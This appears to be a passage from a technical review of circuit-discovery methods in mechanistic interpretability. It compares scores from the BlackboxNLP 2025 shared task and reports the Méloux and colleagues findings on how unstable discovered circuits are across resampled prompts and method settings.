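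However, using the same replacement doesn't guarantee a good score. For Qwen on the IOI task, attribution patching had a CPR of 0.26 with the paired prompt, about the same as random circuits, compared with 0.71 with the mean and 0.70 with the optimal constant. Mueller and colleagues trained the constants separately, whereas Li and Janson also train them together with the mask, so this was not a full test of optimal ablation.

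A circuit that omits one of two redundant heads can still reach an *f* of 1 whichever replacement is used, just as it can pass causal scrubbing. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they can check whether a circuit is complete only in the model with the planted circuit.

Later entries have improved the scores modestly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from three teams. One team averaged three kinds of attribution patching with a learned mask and reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 on IOI. The same table gives 2.30 for exact patching, but that figure matches the earlier result on the public test set. Arad and colleagues scored the entries on the private set, where Mueller and colleagues report 2.39 for exact patching, so the team's real lead is probably about 0.04.

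Another team discarded connections whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training prompts. This method had some of the lowest CMDs, including 0.01 for Qwen on IOI. But for Llama on the color questions, the method's CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients from input to input.

### How much the discovered circuits vary

A method that finds a different circuit each time can't be finding the one true mechanism, even if every circuit scores well. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, choosing a later year, and matching a verb to its subject.

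With exact patching in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average. The average can still be useful, because averaging over 100 prompts reduces the random error to a tenth of what it is for a single prompt. But the variation can easily move a connection with a middling score into or out of a circuit.

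To test whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 samples from the same prompts, with replacement, and used integrated gradients to search for a circuit in each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either one.

| What changed | Average overlap | Prompts where the circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
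| Sample drawn from the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Wording of the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits have 100 connections each, an overlap of 0.561 means they share about 72. The rows are not fully comparable because the researchers did not reword the prompts for the verb task. The circuits in the first row also often failed to reproduce the model's answers, so some of the instability comes from poor circuits.

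Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the same basic method, which differed in the replacement they used and in how they combined scores across prompts, found circuits with 28 and 10 connections. Each circuit disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, yet the two shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains only part of this, since the overlap would have been 0.36 if the larger circuit had contained the whole smaller one.

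The IOI results for the same model are weaker evidence, although they look just as dramatic, with an overlap of 0.071 in one case. The IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

Redundant heads could produce this pattern, as with the learned gates of Nam and colleagues. Méloux and colleagues note that noise in the scores or a few borderline connections could also produce it. They recommend repeating each search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8.
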